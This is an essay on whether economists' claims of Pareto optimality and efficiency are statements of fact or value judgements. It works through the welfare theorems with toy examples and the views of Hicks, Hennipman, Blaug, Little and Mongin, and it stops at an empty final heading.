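# Can economists identify an optimum? Subjective value, welfare economics and the value judgements in claims of efficiency

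## What economists mean by an optimum

Welfare economics is the study of how well an economy serves the people who live in it. Its main terms of praise are "optimal", which describes a state of the economy, and "efficient", which can also describe a market or a policy. Economists and philosophers have disagreed since the early twentieth century about whether calling something optimal or efficient is a statement of fact, like a report of the price of bread, or always rests on a judgement about what is good.

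An example shows what economists mean by "this tax is inefficient". Suppose a customer would pay up to six dollars for a loaf of bread and a baker would sell it for four dollars or more. Both gain at any price in between. If the government then taxes every loaf three dollars, the customer's six dollars cannot cover both the baker's four and the tax, so the two do not trade and the government collects nothing from this loaf. Economists call the most money a person would give up for a thing that person's willingness to pay. The surplus is the gap between what buyers would pay and the least sellers would accept, added up over all trades. The tax has eliminated two dollars of surplus on this loaf.

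Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but calling the tax inefficient can mean three different things. The most modest claim is that the tax blocks a trade that both people want. A bolder claim is that the whole country's surplus is smaller than it would be without the tax. This is harder to interpret, because the tax still raises revenue on the loaves that do sell, and if that revenue buys somebody's medicine, the total adds the patient's dollars to the baker's. The third claim, which is what a politician who calls the tax inefficient usually means, is that the government ought to repeal it. People easily move from the first claim to the third, and much of the dispute is about what, if anything, justifies that move.

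### Value as a ranking

Most modern economists accept subjective value, the view that a thing's value lies in how a person ranks it against the alternatives and not in the thing itself. Daniel Hausman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003), gives the example of water, which is very useful but cheap where it is plentiful, because one more glass matters little to anyone there. Early theorists of choice such as William Stanley Jevons, writing in 1871, thought that people arrange their spending to get the most happiness from it. Twentieth-century economists kept the idea that people rank alternatives but stopped treating the ranking as a measure of happiness. They assume that a person can compare any two alternatives and that the person's preferences are consistent, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk.

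Economists still attach numbers to such rankings for convenience. These numbers, called ordinal utility, record only the order of one person's preferences, and their size has no meaning. If a person prefers tea to coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for coffee will do, and so will 1,000 and minus 5. Vilfredo Pareto, the Italian economist after whom the modern optimum is named, held to this so firmly that he replaced the word "utility" with "ophelimity", according to *The Paretian System*, the HET Website's history of his school.

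Economists also divide their subject into a positive branch, about what is, and a normative branch, about what is good or ought to be. A value judgement is a normative claim that the speaker makes rather than reports. For example, "Voters hate this tax" is a report, while "This tax is unjust" is a value judgement. Hausman writes that most economists regard the bulk of their work as positive, meaning that it helps policymakers choose means and has no bearing on their ends. Welfare economics is hard to place in either branch. According to a textbook summary from the publisher McGraw Hill, it deals with "normative issues or value judgements" and aims to assess how well the economy works. But in the same summary, only the desirable degree of equity, meaning fairness in how welfare is spread across people, counts as a "pure value judgement", and efficiency is a concept that economists try to keep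 separate from equity. A student could conclude that efficiency is a less pure value judgement, or not one at all.

### Ann and Ben

Two people and two goods are enough to define the terms. Ann has 8 apples and 2 loaves, and Ben has 2 apples and 8 loaves. Each scores a bundle by multiplying the number of apples by the number of loaves, so each prefers a more even mix when the total number of items is the same. Both start with a score of 16.

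If Ann gives Ben one apple for one loaf, both move up to 21. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off by their own ranking and nobody worse off. Two more swaps leave each with 5 apples and 5 loaves and move both up to 25. After that, no change can help one of them without hurting the other. Economists call such a state, where no Pareto improvement is possible, a Pareto optimum or an efficient state.

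The optima in this small economy are exactly the divisions that give each person as many apples as loaves. If Ann has more apples than loaves, Ben must have fewer apples than loaves by the same margin, because there are ten of each good. A small enough one-for-one swap then raises both their products, so the division is not an optimum. The same is true if Ann has more loaves than apples, with the swap reversed. If Ann has 5 of each, any bundle she ranks at least as high must contain at least 10 items, since 25 is the largest product that 10 items can give. That leaves Ben with at most 10 items, and the best bundle of 10 is the 5 and 5 he already has. The same reasoning works when Ann has any other equal amount of each good.

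| Ann holds (apples, loaves) | Ben holds (apples, loaves) | Ann's number | Ben's number | Pareto improvement on the start? | Pareto optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 16 | 16 | (the start) | No |
| 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 21 | 21 | Yes | No |
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 25 | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 36 | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| 9.9, 9.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 98.01 | 0.01 | No | Yes |

Only the optima that give Ann between 4 and 6 of each good leave neither person worse off than at the start. Below 4, she would rather have kept her original bundle, and above 6, Ben would rather have kept his. But a division that gives Ann 9.9 of each good is also an optimum, because any change that helped Ben would make Ann worse off. The criterion therefore identifies a set of divisions rather than a single best one.

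The Pareto criterion does not rank every optimum above every inefficient state. The starting division is inefficient and the 9.9 division is efficient, but moving from the first to the second is not a Pareto improvement, because Ben drops from 16 to 0.01. An efficient state is therefore a Pareto improvement on some inefficient states but not on all of them.

An economist cannot choose among the optima by adding up the two people's numbers, because the numbers are ordinal and their square roots would record exactly the same rankings. With the original numbers, the sum is 50 at 5 and 5 and 98.02 at the 9.9 division, which would favour giving Ann nearly everything. With square roots, both sums are 10. If we take square roots again, the equal division has the higher sum, at about 4.5 to 3.5. The result changes each time, although Ann's and Ben's preferences stay the same. The economics writer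 Steve Randy Waldmann (2014) gives a simpler example in *Welfare Economics*. If one person's chocolate bar carries the number 3 and another person's the number 300, it does not follow that the second person should get the chocolate.

Surplus is measured in dollars, so it can be added across people. Alfred Marshall, the Cambridge economist who made the idea standard, split it into consumers' surplus, the buyers' willingness to pay less the price, and producers' surplus, the price less what the sellers would accept. (At a price of five dollars, the customer and the baker would each have had a surplus of one dollar.) Marshall inferred willingness to pay from the demand curve. According to Mark Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, this gives a fair measure for a market as a whole if most people in the market have similar incomes.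 Where incomes differ widely, a rich buyer's willingness to pay six dollars for a loaf may reflect wealth more than hunger, so it is unclear what the total measures.

### The two welfare theorems

Ann and Ben reached their optimum by haggling. The two fundamental theorems of welfare economics concern people who trade at market prices.

According to the first theorem, every competitive equilibrium is a Pareto optimum. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices, with the trades people make at them, such that everyone buys the bundle they rank highest among those they can afford, firms earn the largest profit they can, and the amounts people want to buy match the amounts on sale. The theorem needs several assumptions:

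- No buyer or seller is big enough to move a price.
- There is a market for everything people care about, so that nobody suffers or enjoys side effects, such as smoke, that no one pays for.
- People know what they are buying.
- Everyone would always like at least a little more of something.

If apples and loaves cost one dollar each, Ann's 8 apples and 2 loaves are worth ten dollars, and so are Ben's goods. With that money, Ann and Ben each buy 5 apples and 5 loaves. Together they buy exactly the 10 apples and 10 loaves available, so the market is in equilibrium.

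To see why this must be an optimum, suppose there is another division that Ann prefers to her 5 and 5 and that Ben ranks no lower than his. Ann's new bundle must cost more than ten dollars, or she would have bought it. Ben's must cost at least ten, or he could have bought it plus a little extra and been better off. Together the two bundles cost more than twenty dollars. But all the apples and loaves are worth exactly twenty, so the new division requires more apples or loaves than there are. The proof is the same for millions of people. Production adds one step, which is that firms already make the output worth most at the going prices, so no other feasible output is worth as much as the new division would cost.

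Much of the argument's appeal is that it never compares Ann's gain with Ben's. Blaug lists economies of scale among the theorem's exceptions, but they raise a different kind of difficulty from the others. If bigger firms always have lower unit costs, there may be no equilibrium with small, price-taking firms, and then the theorem does not apply.

Conversely, by the second theorem, any Pareto optimum can be a competitive equilibrium if the government first redistributes what people own. To give Ann 9.9 of each good, for example, the government could hand her 10 apples and 9.8 loaves and leave Ben with a fifth of a loaf. With both goods priced at a dollar, Ben would sell Ann a tenth of a loaf for a tenth of an apple, which would leave her with 9.9 of each. This theorem needs stronger assumptions than the first. People must like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as well as either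 one, and there must be no economies of scale. The government must also redistribute through lump-sum transfers, which are taxes and payments whose size nobody can alter by behaving differently.

Some textbook authors draw strong advice from it. Ross Starr, whom Blaug quotes, concludes that governments do not need to provide housing, schooling or medical care directly, because they can redistribute income and leave the rest to markets.

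### What the theorems do not show

Knut Wicksell, a Swedish contemporary of Pareto, thought it "almost self-evident" that free competition leads to a Pareto optimum, and thought Pareto had made too much of this result. According to the HET Website, there are infinitely many Pareto optima, and the competitive outcome is one of them, but the best state of society may be another. For example, if Ann had started with 9.9 of everything, she would still have had 9.9 of everything after trading in the market.

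Marc Fleurbaey, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, points out that many results in normative economics are mathematical theorems, and that a person can accept them without endorsing the values they help to clarify. "Every competitive equilibrium is a Pareto optimum" is true in the way a theorem of geometry is true. Anyone who concludes from it that competitive markets are good has added the premise that it is good to leave no Pareto improvement unmade. The argument starts over whether this premise is as harmless as it looks, and whether the word "efficient" already contains it.

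Actual economies also depart from the assumptions, and removing one departure need not help if others remain, as Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in their theory of the second best. For example, a monopolist who pollutes keeps output low to keep prices high, which also limits the smoke. Breaking up the monopoly may leave the town worse off, because more output means more smoke.

Lump-sum transfers are a bigger problem. Harold Hotelling, who brought them into the discussion in 1938, thought that taxes on land rent, inheritances and even income would qualify, but critics immediately objected that people can respond to an income tax by earning less. A tax on everyone whose surname begins with a vowel would qualify, but it would be politically impossible. To reach a chosen optimum, officials would have to know each person's tastes and abilities, which people have good reason to hide.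 William Baumol called the second theorem a "fairy tale". According to Blaug, he argued that governments make such transfers to correct the unwelcome effects of some use of resources on distribution, which gives both payers and recipients a reason to change what they do, so the transfers are not lump-sum.

*Summary of Welfare Statements* (2025), a course handout from the Athens University of Economics and Business (AUEB), contains a "third" welfare theorem, which states that under the usual assumptions a policy is inefficient if it makes different people face different relative prices. The bread tax does this, because the customer pays a price that includes the tax and the baker receives a price without it. The opening claim is therefore provable under those assumptions. But the government presumably wanted the revenue, and the more efficient alternative is a lump-sum tax that raises the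 same amount. If no government can levy one, the bread tax is inefficient only compared with an unavailable alternative. An economist may still find that comparison useful as a measure of what the tax costs, but it is a weak reason to repeal the tax.

Textbooks give the theorems many pages and then admit that they do not apply to the real world. Blaug suspects this is because economists fear that nobody will separate efficiency from equity unless a mathematical theorem enshrines the separation. That is a guess about motives, and the theorems' validity does not depend on it. His historical complaint is better supported. Many textbooks present the first theorem as a mathematical version of Adam Smith's "invisible hand", which Blaug calls a "historical travesty". Smith used "competition" to mean rivalry between traders, and he admired commercial society for its growth. The theorem concerns static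 efficiency, the best use of given resources, techniques and preferences at one time, and an economy can be efficient in this sense and still grow slowly.

### From Pigou to the new welfare economics

The dispute began in Cambridge with Arthur Cecil Pigou, who treated the choice of a policy as a matter of practical ethics, as John Aldrich describes in *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend* (2023). In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou defined economic welfare as the part of welfare that can be related, directly or indirectly, to a measure in money. He argued that moving income from a rich person to a poorer one of similar temperament must increase total satisfaction, so long as it does not shrink what the country produces. Lionel Robbins (1932), at the London School of Economics, objected that no observation can compare two people's satisfactions and that such claims are therefore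 normative. (Blaug says Robbins called them empirically meaningless, which is stronger than what Robbins wrote.) Many younger economists accepted the objection, which left them with the Pareto criterion. That criterion can seldom be used to judge a policy because, as Fleurbaey notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most public policies hurt somebody. In the "new welfare economics" of the 1930s and 1940s, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to go further with compensation tests, and Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson with social welfare functions.

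Other economists rejected the whole programme, and the philosophical question outlived it. The positions differ over whether anyone can compare two people's satisfactions, whether people's choices show what is good for them, and whether an optimum belongs to a moment or to a stretch of time. The main ones are these:

- Efficiency is a matter of fact, because once people's ends and the available means are given, an observer can find out whether anything goes to waste.
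- Efficiency is an ethical term, because whoever calls a market efficient has already decided whose wants count and that it is good to satisfy them.
- A change is a gain if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay (Kaldor and Hicks).
- Economists should state their values openly, as a rule that ranks whole states of society, and then work out which attainable state ranks highest (Bergson and Samuelson).
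- Only an actual choice reveals what a person prefers, so voluntary exchange is the one thing that economists can show to raise welfare (Murray Rothbard, an American member of the Austrian school, a tradition that began in Vienna).
- No observer can know the optimum in advance, because the knowledge it depends on comes to light only as people trade (Friedrich Hayek and James Buchanan).
- The proper standard for a market is how well people in it discover opportunities and fit their separate plans together (Israel Kirzner and other Austrians).

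## The case that efficiency is a matter of fact

By the late 1930s many economists thought that welfare economics was too unscientific to belong to their subject. They argued that an explanation of how prices form could convince anyone who understood it, but that policy advice could convince only people who shared the adviser's values, so a liberal and a socialist would each need their own welfare economics. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) admitted that he had held this view until recently. He had come to find it "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept", because it gave economists an excuse to avoid live issues.

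Hicks thought economists could assess an economy without bringing in their own values, because people produce and trade to satisfy their wants. An archaeologist can say which of two flint tools works better because somebody made them to do a job, whereas a geologist cannot say this of two layers of rock, which have no purpose. Even an archaeologist who disapproves of hunting can find that one blade skins a deer faster than another. In the same way, Hicks argued, economists can ask how well an economy gives the people in it what they want.

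Hicks saw the obvious gap in the analogy. A flint blade may have one job, but an economy has to serve as many sets of wants as it has people. He compared this to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that all work on different principles. An economist could ignore them all and use his own thermometer, but Hicks thought that was what prophets and social reformers did. Marshall and Pigou had tried to combine the readings, but any total requires weights, even if they are equal, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set to another. He therefore looked only at Pareto improvements, which need no weights.

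### Hicks's test for an optimum

Hicks defined an "optimum organisation" of the economy in the same way as a Pareto optimum. He admitted that there is an "indefinite number" of such optima but thought economists could still test whether a particular state is one.

The main test for an optimum is based on small changes. For any two goods, each person who consumes both has a rate at which they would just be willing to give up a little of one for a little more of the other. Each producer who makes both has a rate at which they must give up one to make a little more of the other. In an optimum, all these rates are the same.

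Hicks illustrated the test with diagrams of two regions that make the same two goods. To put numbers on it, suppose the north must give up one sack of wool to grow another sack of wheat, while the south must give up three. If the north grows two more sacks of wheat and the south grows one fewer, the north loses two sacks of wool and the south gains three. Together they have an extra sack of each good from the same land and labour. As the north grows more wheat, it must give up more wool for each further sack, and the gains end once both regions must give up the same amount of wool for another sack of wheat.

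The test also works for Ann and Ben. At the start Ann, with 8 apples and 2 loaves, would give up nearly 0.4 of an apple for a tenth of a loaf, while Ben, with 2 apples and 8 loaves, would give up a tenth of a loaf for about 0.025 of an apple. Their rates differ, so the starting division fails. When each has 5 apples and 5 loaves, both would swap small amounts one for one, so that division passes. The division that gives Ann 9.9 of each good passes for the same reason. An economist can establish all this without any opinion about which division is fairer.

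Equal rates do not guarantee an optimum. If unit costs fall as output grows, two regions that each make some of both goods may have equal rates and still be able to produce more of everything by specialising. Hicks therefore added further conditions, including one that nobody could gain if producers or consumers dropped a good or took up a new one. He also pointed out that, strictly, economists can apply the test only after the event, because producers act on the prices and costs they expect, and if they guess wrong, a planned optimum will not turn out to be one. These points make an optimum harder to find without requiring the economist to approve of it.

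Hicks was less careful in describing what a Pareto improvement achieves. He first called it an increase in "economic welfare" from any point of view, then corrected this to "an increase in the efficiency of the system as a means of satisfying wants". The factual case depends on the second description, because a puritan who thinks people want the wrong things can deny that their welfare has risen but not that they are getting more of what they want. Hicks did not always keep to that description, and by the end of the article he was discussing when an economist should give a reform "his blessing".

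### Archibald on choices and options

Chris Archibald, an economist at the London School of Economics, made the argument more strictly in 1959. According to Hands (2013), in *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics*, Archibald belonged to a group there who wanted economists to make claims that evidence could refute. Robbins had defined economics as the study of how people pursue their ends with scarce means that have alternative uses, and he had wanted to exclude welfare economics from the science. Archibald argued that welfare economics fits Robbins's definition. If economists may study how one shopper gets the most out of a budget, they may also study how well a market satisfies the wants of many shoppers.

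He took people's own choices as an index and asked how different arrangements change the options open to them. Suppose a government rations tea and coffee at one packet of each per household, and then allows households to swap. Every household can still have what it had before, and some can now have two packets of tea instead. An economist who points this out has described how a rule affects people's options. Someone who thinks everybody should bear a shortage in the same way can accept the description and still oppose swapping.

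Archibald was happy to call this an index of welfare, but he denied that the name made it a value judgement. He wrote that the theorems of welfare economics are about given ends and available means, and "have no prescriptive force". He knew that this would not satisfy readers who wanted welfare economics to "tell them what to do".

In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Mongin (2006) objects that Archibald's version leaves out everything that makes the subject interesting. If "everyone prefers X to Y" means only that everyone would choose X when offered both, the first welfare theorem becomes a claim that economists can test. But the test would amount to checking whether an economy is in competitive equilibrium, and Mongin says there are more direct ways to do that. He thinks nobody can explain why the theorem matters without treating something such as welfare, efficiency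 or freedom as valuable.

A person's reason for asking a question need not be part of the answer. Rothbard (1956), in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, makes this point with an example from medicine. Most doctors look for cures because they want people to recover, but they can find out whether a drug cures a disease without deciding whether anyone ought to cure it. He thought economists could establish the consequences of a policy in the same way.

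### Hennipman and the inefficient Gestapo

Pieter Hennipman, a professor of economics in Amsterdam, was the most persistent defender of the view that efficiency is a matter of fact. According to Fase (2014), in *Het economische gedachtegoed van Pieter Hennipman (1911-1994)*, he was also an editor of the journal *De Economist* for half a century. In 1976 he published an essay on whether Pareto optimality was a value judgement or an analytical tool. He was still arguing in the 1990s that it was an analytical tool, against Blaug, who held that "efficient" is a normative term.

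Hennipman treated efficiency as an end that people may or may not have. An economist can work out how to achieve it without endorsing it, so the resulting recommendations are conditional. For example, an economist could tell the government that if it wants to leave no Pareto improvement unmade, it should let households swap their rations. Someone who does not share that goal has no reason to follow the recommendation, but can still agree that swapping would achieve it.

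In the passages from 1992 that Hands quotes, Hennipman conceded that economists use welfare economics to say how practical problems should be solved. He argued only that they do not have to, and called this "a free methodological choice". He also maintained that "welfare" in economics has traditionally meant whatever people prefer, with no suggestion that satisfying those preferences is desirable in any higher sense.

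His best-known example concerns the secret police of Nazi Germany. "One may very well prefer an inefficient to an efficient Gestapo", he wrote. Most people would say that efficiency made the Gestapo worse, so "efficient" is not always a word of praise.

A police force is efficient if it achieves its chiefs' aims at little cost, whereas a Pareto optimum takes account of everyone's preferences, including the victims'. But a similar example applies to Pareto optima. Suppose that every way of freeing a prisoner would leave at least one officer worse off by the officer's own ranking, and that no other Pareto improvement is available. Then the country is at a Pareto optimum with its prisons full, and an economist could establish this while still wanting to free everyone.

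Mongin doubts that "take the ends as given" is a good description of economics. He accepts it for archaeology, where a researcher can fix one end and compare the means to it. Economists study people who also weigh one end against another, such as a cheap holiday against an expensive car. This is a bigger problem for the flint analogy than for Hicks's definition of an optimum, which uses each person's whole ranking and so already includes these trade-offs.

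Mongin's evidence about how economists behave is more damaging. Milton Friedman and other monetarists, who stressed the control of the money supply, proposed that central banks should let it grow by a fixed percentage each year. They discussed how a bank could hit this target, but Mongin says most of their work went into defending the target itself, which meant weighing the harm done by inflation against temporary gains in employment. Hennipman showed that economists can give purely conditional advice, but they often give another kind.

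### The economist who advises a central bank

Rothbard accepted that economists can establish facts about means and ends, but he denied that they can stay neutral once they advise anyone. His example is an economist at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, who takes the bank's goals as given and recommends the best way to reach them. If the economist believes that the whole system is harmful, Rothbard argued, the best course may be to recommend whatever would make the bank bad at its job. An economist who gives good advice instead must therefore support the bank's goals. Rothbard made the same argument about business in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, where he wrote that an economist hired by a businessman is implicitly committed to the view that raising that businessman's profits is good. He also denied that economists could stay neutral by deferring to the decisions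 of the political system, since deferring is also an ethical choice.

The truth of a conditional statement is separate from the act of telling it to somebody. "If the Federal Reserve buys bonds, interest rates will fall" is true or false whoever says it and whatever they think of the Federal Reserve. An economist who asserts it is linking a policy to a result without saying that the result is good. But Mongin points out that "if markets are competitive, they are efficient" can be a theorem, a factual claim or a value judgement, depending on what the speaker means by "efficient".

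Telling someone the truth can be morally wrong. A chemist who tells a would-be poisoner the fatal dose makes a true statement and also helps with a murder. Rothbard's objection applies to acts of this kind. An economist who shows a central bank how to reach its goals is helping it to reach them, and other people can reasonably ask the economist to justify that help.

The objection does not apply to the conditional statement, as Rothbard's own example shows. An economist who wants to make the Federal Reserve less effective has to know which policy would serve its goals in order to recommend a different one. The recommendation is sabotage only because another policy would serve those goals better, so the example assumes that there is a fact about which policy works.

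Rothbard also overstated what an adviser's help reveals. An economist could want to abolish the Federal Reserve and still help it avoid a recession, reasoning that a badly run central bank hurts more people than a well-run one. Giving the advice is an ethical choice, but it does not show that the adviser shares all the client's aims.

Rothbard took his example from Clarence Philbrook's *"Realism" in Policy Espousal* (1953), but Philbrook's own complaint was narrower. He thought an economist could advise the Federal Reserve on how best to use its powers without questioning the banking system as a whole, and wrote that this kind of specialisation "raises no problem". In his view, the economist is at fault for letting people take the work as an endorsement of the system without having studied the alternatives, or for hiding a belief that another system would be better. Someone who thinks the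 American states should have more power, for example, can say so openly and still give good advice on running a federal programme. Philbrook also restricted the word "advice" to recommendations without an "if you want this" clause, so his criticism does not cover the conditional recommendations that Hennipman had in mind.

Philbrook's concern about honesty still matters for Hennipman's position, because listeners easily miss the "if". A finance minister whose hired expert calls the bread tax inefficient will probably take this as advice to repeal it. An expert who means only that the tax prevents some Pareto improvements should say so, and add that whether to repeal the tax depends on what else the minister wants.

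### What the factual reading gives up

Archibald and Hennipman accepted that this neutrality limits what economists can conclude. On their reading, as Hands puts it, the economist labels an allocation efficient "and that is the end of it". The label does not imply that the allocation is better than any other, or that a government should try to bring it about.

A purely factual claim of efficiency therefore gives nobody a reason to act, and a politician who wants to repeal the bread tax has to find a reason elsewhere. Hicks had hoped economists could address live issues. On the strictly factual reading, they can tell a government which trades its tax prevents, but they cannot tell it, as economists, that preventing those trades is a mistake.

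## The case that calling a market efficient is a value judgement

Blaug doubted that economists could use "efficient" as sparingly as Archibald and Hennipman proposed. He accepted welfare economics as a legitimate part of economics but thought economists had caused immense confusion by pretending they could judge efficiency without making value judgements. Bergson and Samuelson also thought welfare economics involved ethics, but Hands points out that they located the ethics in the social welfare function, the rule that ranks whole states of society. Blaug located it one step earlier, in the concept of a Pareto optimum, which Pareto had regarded as pure economics.

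### Blaug's three postulates

In 1978 Blaug listed three assumptions behind the Pareto optimum and called them "undeniably" judgements of value:

1. Every individual is the best judge of their own welfare.
2. The welfare of society consists only of the welfare of individuals.
3. Nobody may compare the welfare of one individual with that of another.

Blaug argued that no observation could ever force anyone to give up the claim that consumers are the best judges of what is good for them, and concluded that it must be a value judgement. But the same is true of "all bachelors are unmarried", which is a definition rather than a value judgement. Hands adds that the answer depends on what "good for them" means. If it means whatever helps a person's genes to survive, researchers could check whether people choose well. If it means whatever the person considers ethically good, checking is difficult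 because nobody else can see into that person's mind. The claim is an ethical one only if "good" refers to some universal standard.

Hennipman replied that the postulate is a value judgement only for someone who already treats a Pareto optimum as a goal of policy. He is right about the definition of a Pareto optimum, which refers only to people's own rankings. But economists usually go on to make claims such as that a cigarette ban makes a smoker "worse off". If they mean that his life goes worse, they have assumed that he judges his own welfare correctly.

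The problem is harder when people's choices contradict one another, because it is unclear which choice an economist should respect. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2025) find no consensus on how to infer welfare in such cases and argue that theorists must state the values they rely on. They propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, called "consumer autonomy", which allows for people's mistakes.

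The claim that only individual welfare counts excludes anything that is not good for somebody, such as the survival of a beetle that nobody cares about. Mongin's example is the state's role in making citizens more knowledgeable or virtuous, which even very liberal theories of the state accept to some degree. Standard social welfare functions cannot take this role into account, because they treat people's preferences as fixed and education changes them.

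Hennipman gave the same reply. *Ethics and technique in welfare economics* partly supports him by distinguishing an ethical theory of well-being from the measure of individual utility that economists use in practice. Someone may count only individual utility because the data contain nothing else, and would need the ethical theory only to say that the state with the highest score is the best.

Blaug's case is weakest on the postulate that one person's welfare cannot be compared with another's. Hennipman denied that this postulate was "undeniably" a value judgement, and Hands agrees with him. Whether anyone can make such comparisons might be an empirical question, which brain scans could one day help to answer, or a question about the limits of economists' methods. The postulate explains why some economists refuse to go beyond the Pareto criterion, but the definition of a Pareto optimum does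 not need it. Utilitarians compare people's welfare in order to add it up, and they still accept that a change which benefits someone and harms nobody raises the total.

Blaug answered that judgements about method are normative too. He meant rules such as "scientists should test their theories severely", which tell people what to do without being moral rules. Hennipman accused him of changing the meaning of the word, since economists normally use "normative" to mean "ethical". Hands concludes that they were arguing at cross-purposes. Blaug said that welfare economics depends on norms of some kind, Hennipman denied that it depends on ethical norms, and both could be right.

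Hands offers Blaug a better example of a norm that is not ethical. Economists usually assume that a person's preferences are consistent, rather than checking by observation, because they think a rational person's preferences would be, and "rational" is a standard that people can fail to meet. Welfare economics is therefore not free of norms. But the theory of how shoppers respond to prices makes the same assumption, so the assumption is no reason to think welfare economics less factual than the rest of economics.

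### Little on words that recommend

Ian Little, an Oxford economist, was more interested in what people do when they use words like "welfare" than in hidden assumptions. In *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), he tried to separate the parts of the theory that anyone could verify from normative judgements about policy. According to Mongin, he drew on emotivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes and influence those of other people rather than describe the world. For Little, an economist who says that a reform would increase welfare is recommending it. Even if the economist gives "welfare" a special definition, listeners will still hear the word as praise. Little did not want to remove the value judgements, because he thought people study welfare out of a moral interest in it and would otherwise not have much to say about it.

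The same is true of "efficient". As Hands remarks, economists could have called a Pareto optimum "horrible", but they chose a word that people like. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* (2023) quotes the health economist Uwe Reinhardt's warning that someone who speaks of efficiency may be playing politics in the guise of science, may be working for an interest group, or may be an economist who never understood the term.

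The best reply to Little is that a statement can be true or false whatever effect it has on listeners, which is similar to the reply to Rothbard's objection about advisers. Context can also cancel the praise implied by the word "efficient", as in Hennipman's remark about the Gestapo.

If economists replaced "efficient" with an invented label, such as "type P", they could still prove every theorem about competitive markets, but their results would no longer sound like advice. Little's argument is therefore stronger against economists' advice than against their theorems. He may not have objected to this conclusion, since Mongin traces the strictly factual reading held by Archibald and his colleagues to a hint in Little's book.

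### Words that describe and judge at once

The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the economist Vivian Walsh went further than Little, arguing that some words, which philosophers call "thick", mix fact and value so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. Putnam's main example, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), was "cruel". A historian who calls an emperor cruel both describes and condemns him. Defining a cruel person as one who causes great pain does not isolate the factual part, because surgeons caused great pain before there were anaesthetics and were not usually cruel, while a person can be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. To know which acts count as cruel, one has to understand what people object to in them. Putnam and Walsh argued that economists need thick words to describe destitution or well-being properly.

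In everyday use, "efficient" is also a thick term, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Suppose a factory makes more shoes from the same leather by working its staff to exhaustion. Two observers could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the factory has become more efficient, because one of them counts the exhaustion as a loss.

However, the technical definition of efficiency avoids this problem. Working out which acts are cruel requires some grasp of what is wrong with cruelty, but a computer could work out which divisions of apples and loaves between Ann and Ben are Pareto optima. Putnam and Walsh's argument therefore succeeds against economists who prove a result about efficiency in the technical sense and then present it as a result about efficiency in the everyday sense.

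Putnam and Walsh also blamed logical positivism, the philosophy of the Vienna Circle, for making economists' descriptions so thin. O'Neill and Uebel (2008) reply that Otto Neurath, a member of the Circle, wrote richly descriptive political economy. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta replied in 2005 that economists who disagree about policy mostly disagree about facts. He may be right, but their claims can still depend on value judgements that they all share.

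### Mongin's two questions

Mongin thought that earlier writers had failed to distinguish evaluative statements from the act of making a value judgement. A statement is evaluative if it uses an evaluative word such as "good" or "just". An economist makes a value judgement only by sincerely asserting such a statement. An actor playing Hamlet, for example, does not make Hamlet's judgements by speaking his lines.

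Mongin's economic example of an evaluative statement that is not a value judgement involves Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve. Suppose Greenspan writes in a press release that higher interest rates would slow the recovery, and that this would be bad. He might privately welcome a slowdown and want only to convince the markets that rates will not change.

Anyone who hears "this market is efficient" should therefore ask which sense of "efficient" the speaker intends, and whether the speaker means it. Mongin thinks even "prefers" is evaluative, because preferring Bordeaux to Burgundy means believing that Bordeaux is preferable. But an economist who reports that Dan prefers Bordeaux, or that everyone prefers one allocation to another, describes other people's evaluations without making one of their own.

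Mongin compares four positions on whether economists can or should be neutral in their professional work:

| Position | Claim | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong neutrality | Economists should never make value judgements | Robbins |
| Weak neutrality | They may make a few, which are easy to spot and to keep apart from the facts | Bergson, Samuelson, Little |
| Strong non-neutrality | Values enter everything they do | Gunnar Myrdal |
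| Weak non-neutrality | They make many value judgements, some of them hard to spot or to separate from facts, but part of economics is purely factual | Mongin |

He rejects strong neutrality partly because Robbins considered only ethical evaluations. Economists constantly call behaviour rational, and they mean this as an evaluation, though not a moral one. He argues against the Swedish economist Myrdal that a researcher can study income inequality in France without thinking it good or bad, and that nobody needs values to count tons of cement. Laera (2025), in *Value neutrality and the question of ends in teleological economic definitions*, has since argued that the supposed neutrality of Robbins's definition of economics "conceals a normative stance", which makes it harder for economists to discuss human well-being and collective purpose. That may be a good reason to study other questions,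 but the count of cement is still factual.

Mongin argues mainly against weak neutrality, because it is the usual view among welfare economists. He imagines a development economist who says that people with enough food, basic schooling and health care are not poor. A critic replies that they are poor if they can afford nothing else. The two agree about how these people live, but they cannot settle whether to call it poverty without discussing how bad such a life is. An economist who tried to list the facts about poverty separately from the values would not know where to put this disagreement.

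Values can also enter when economists describe what somebody else believes. The sociologist Max Weber thought a scholar could set out a typical trade unionist's values as a consistent system without endorsing any of them. Mongin objects that if the unionist's opinions conflict, some must be dropped, but logic doesn't determine which, and the scholar might keep the ones the scholar likes. He thinks Kenneth Arrow treated Bergson's views in a similar way in 1951, when he attributed to Bergson the condition that society's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow found this condition compelling, but nothing in Bergson's work supported attributing it to him.

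These examples are good evidence that value judgements are more widespread in economics than Samuelson or Little believed. They do not show that every use of "efficient" expresses one, and Mongin does not claim this.

### The Pareto principle as an ethical claim

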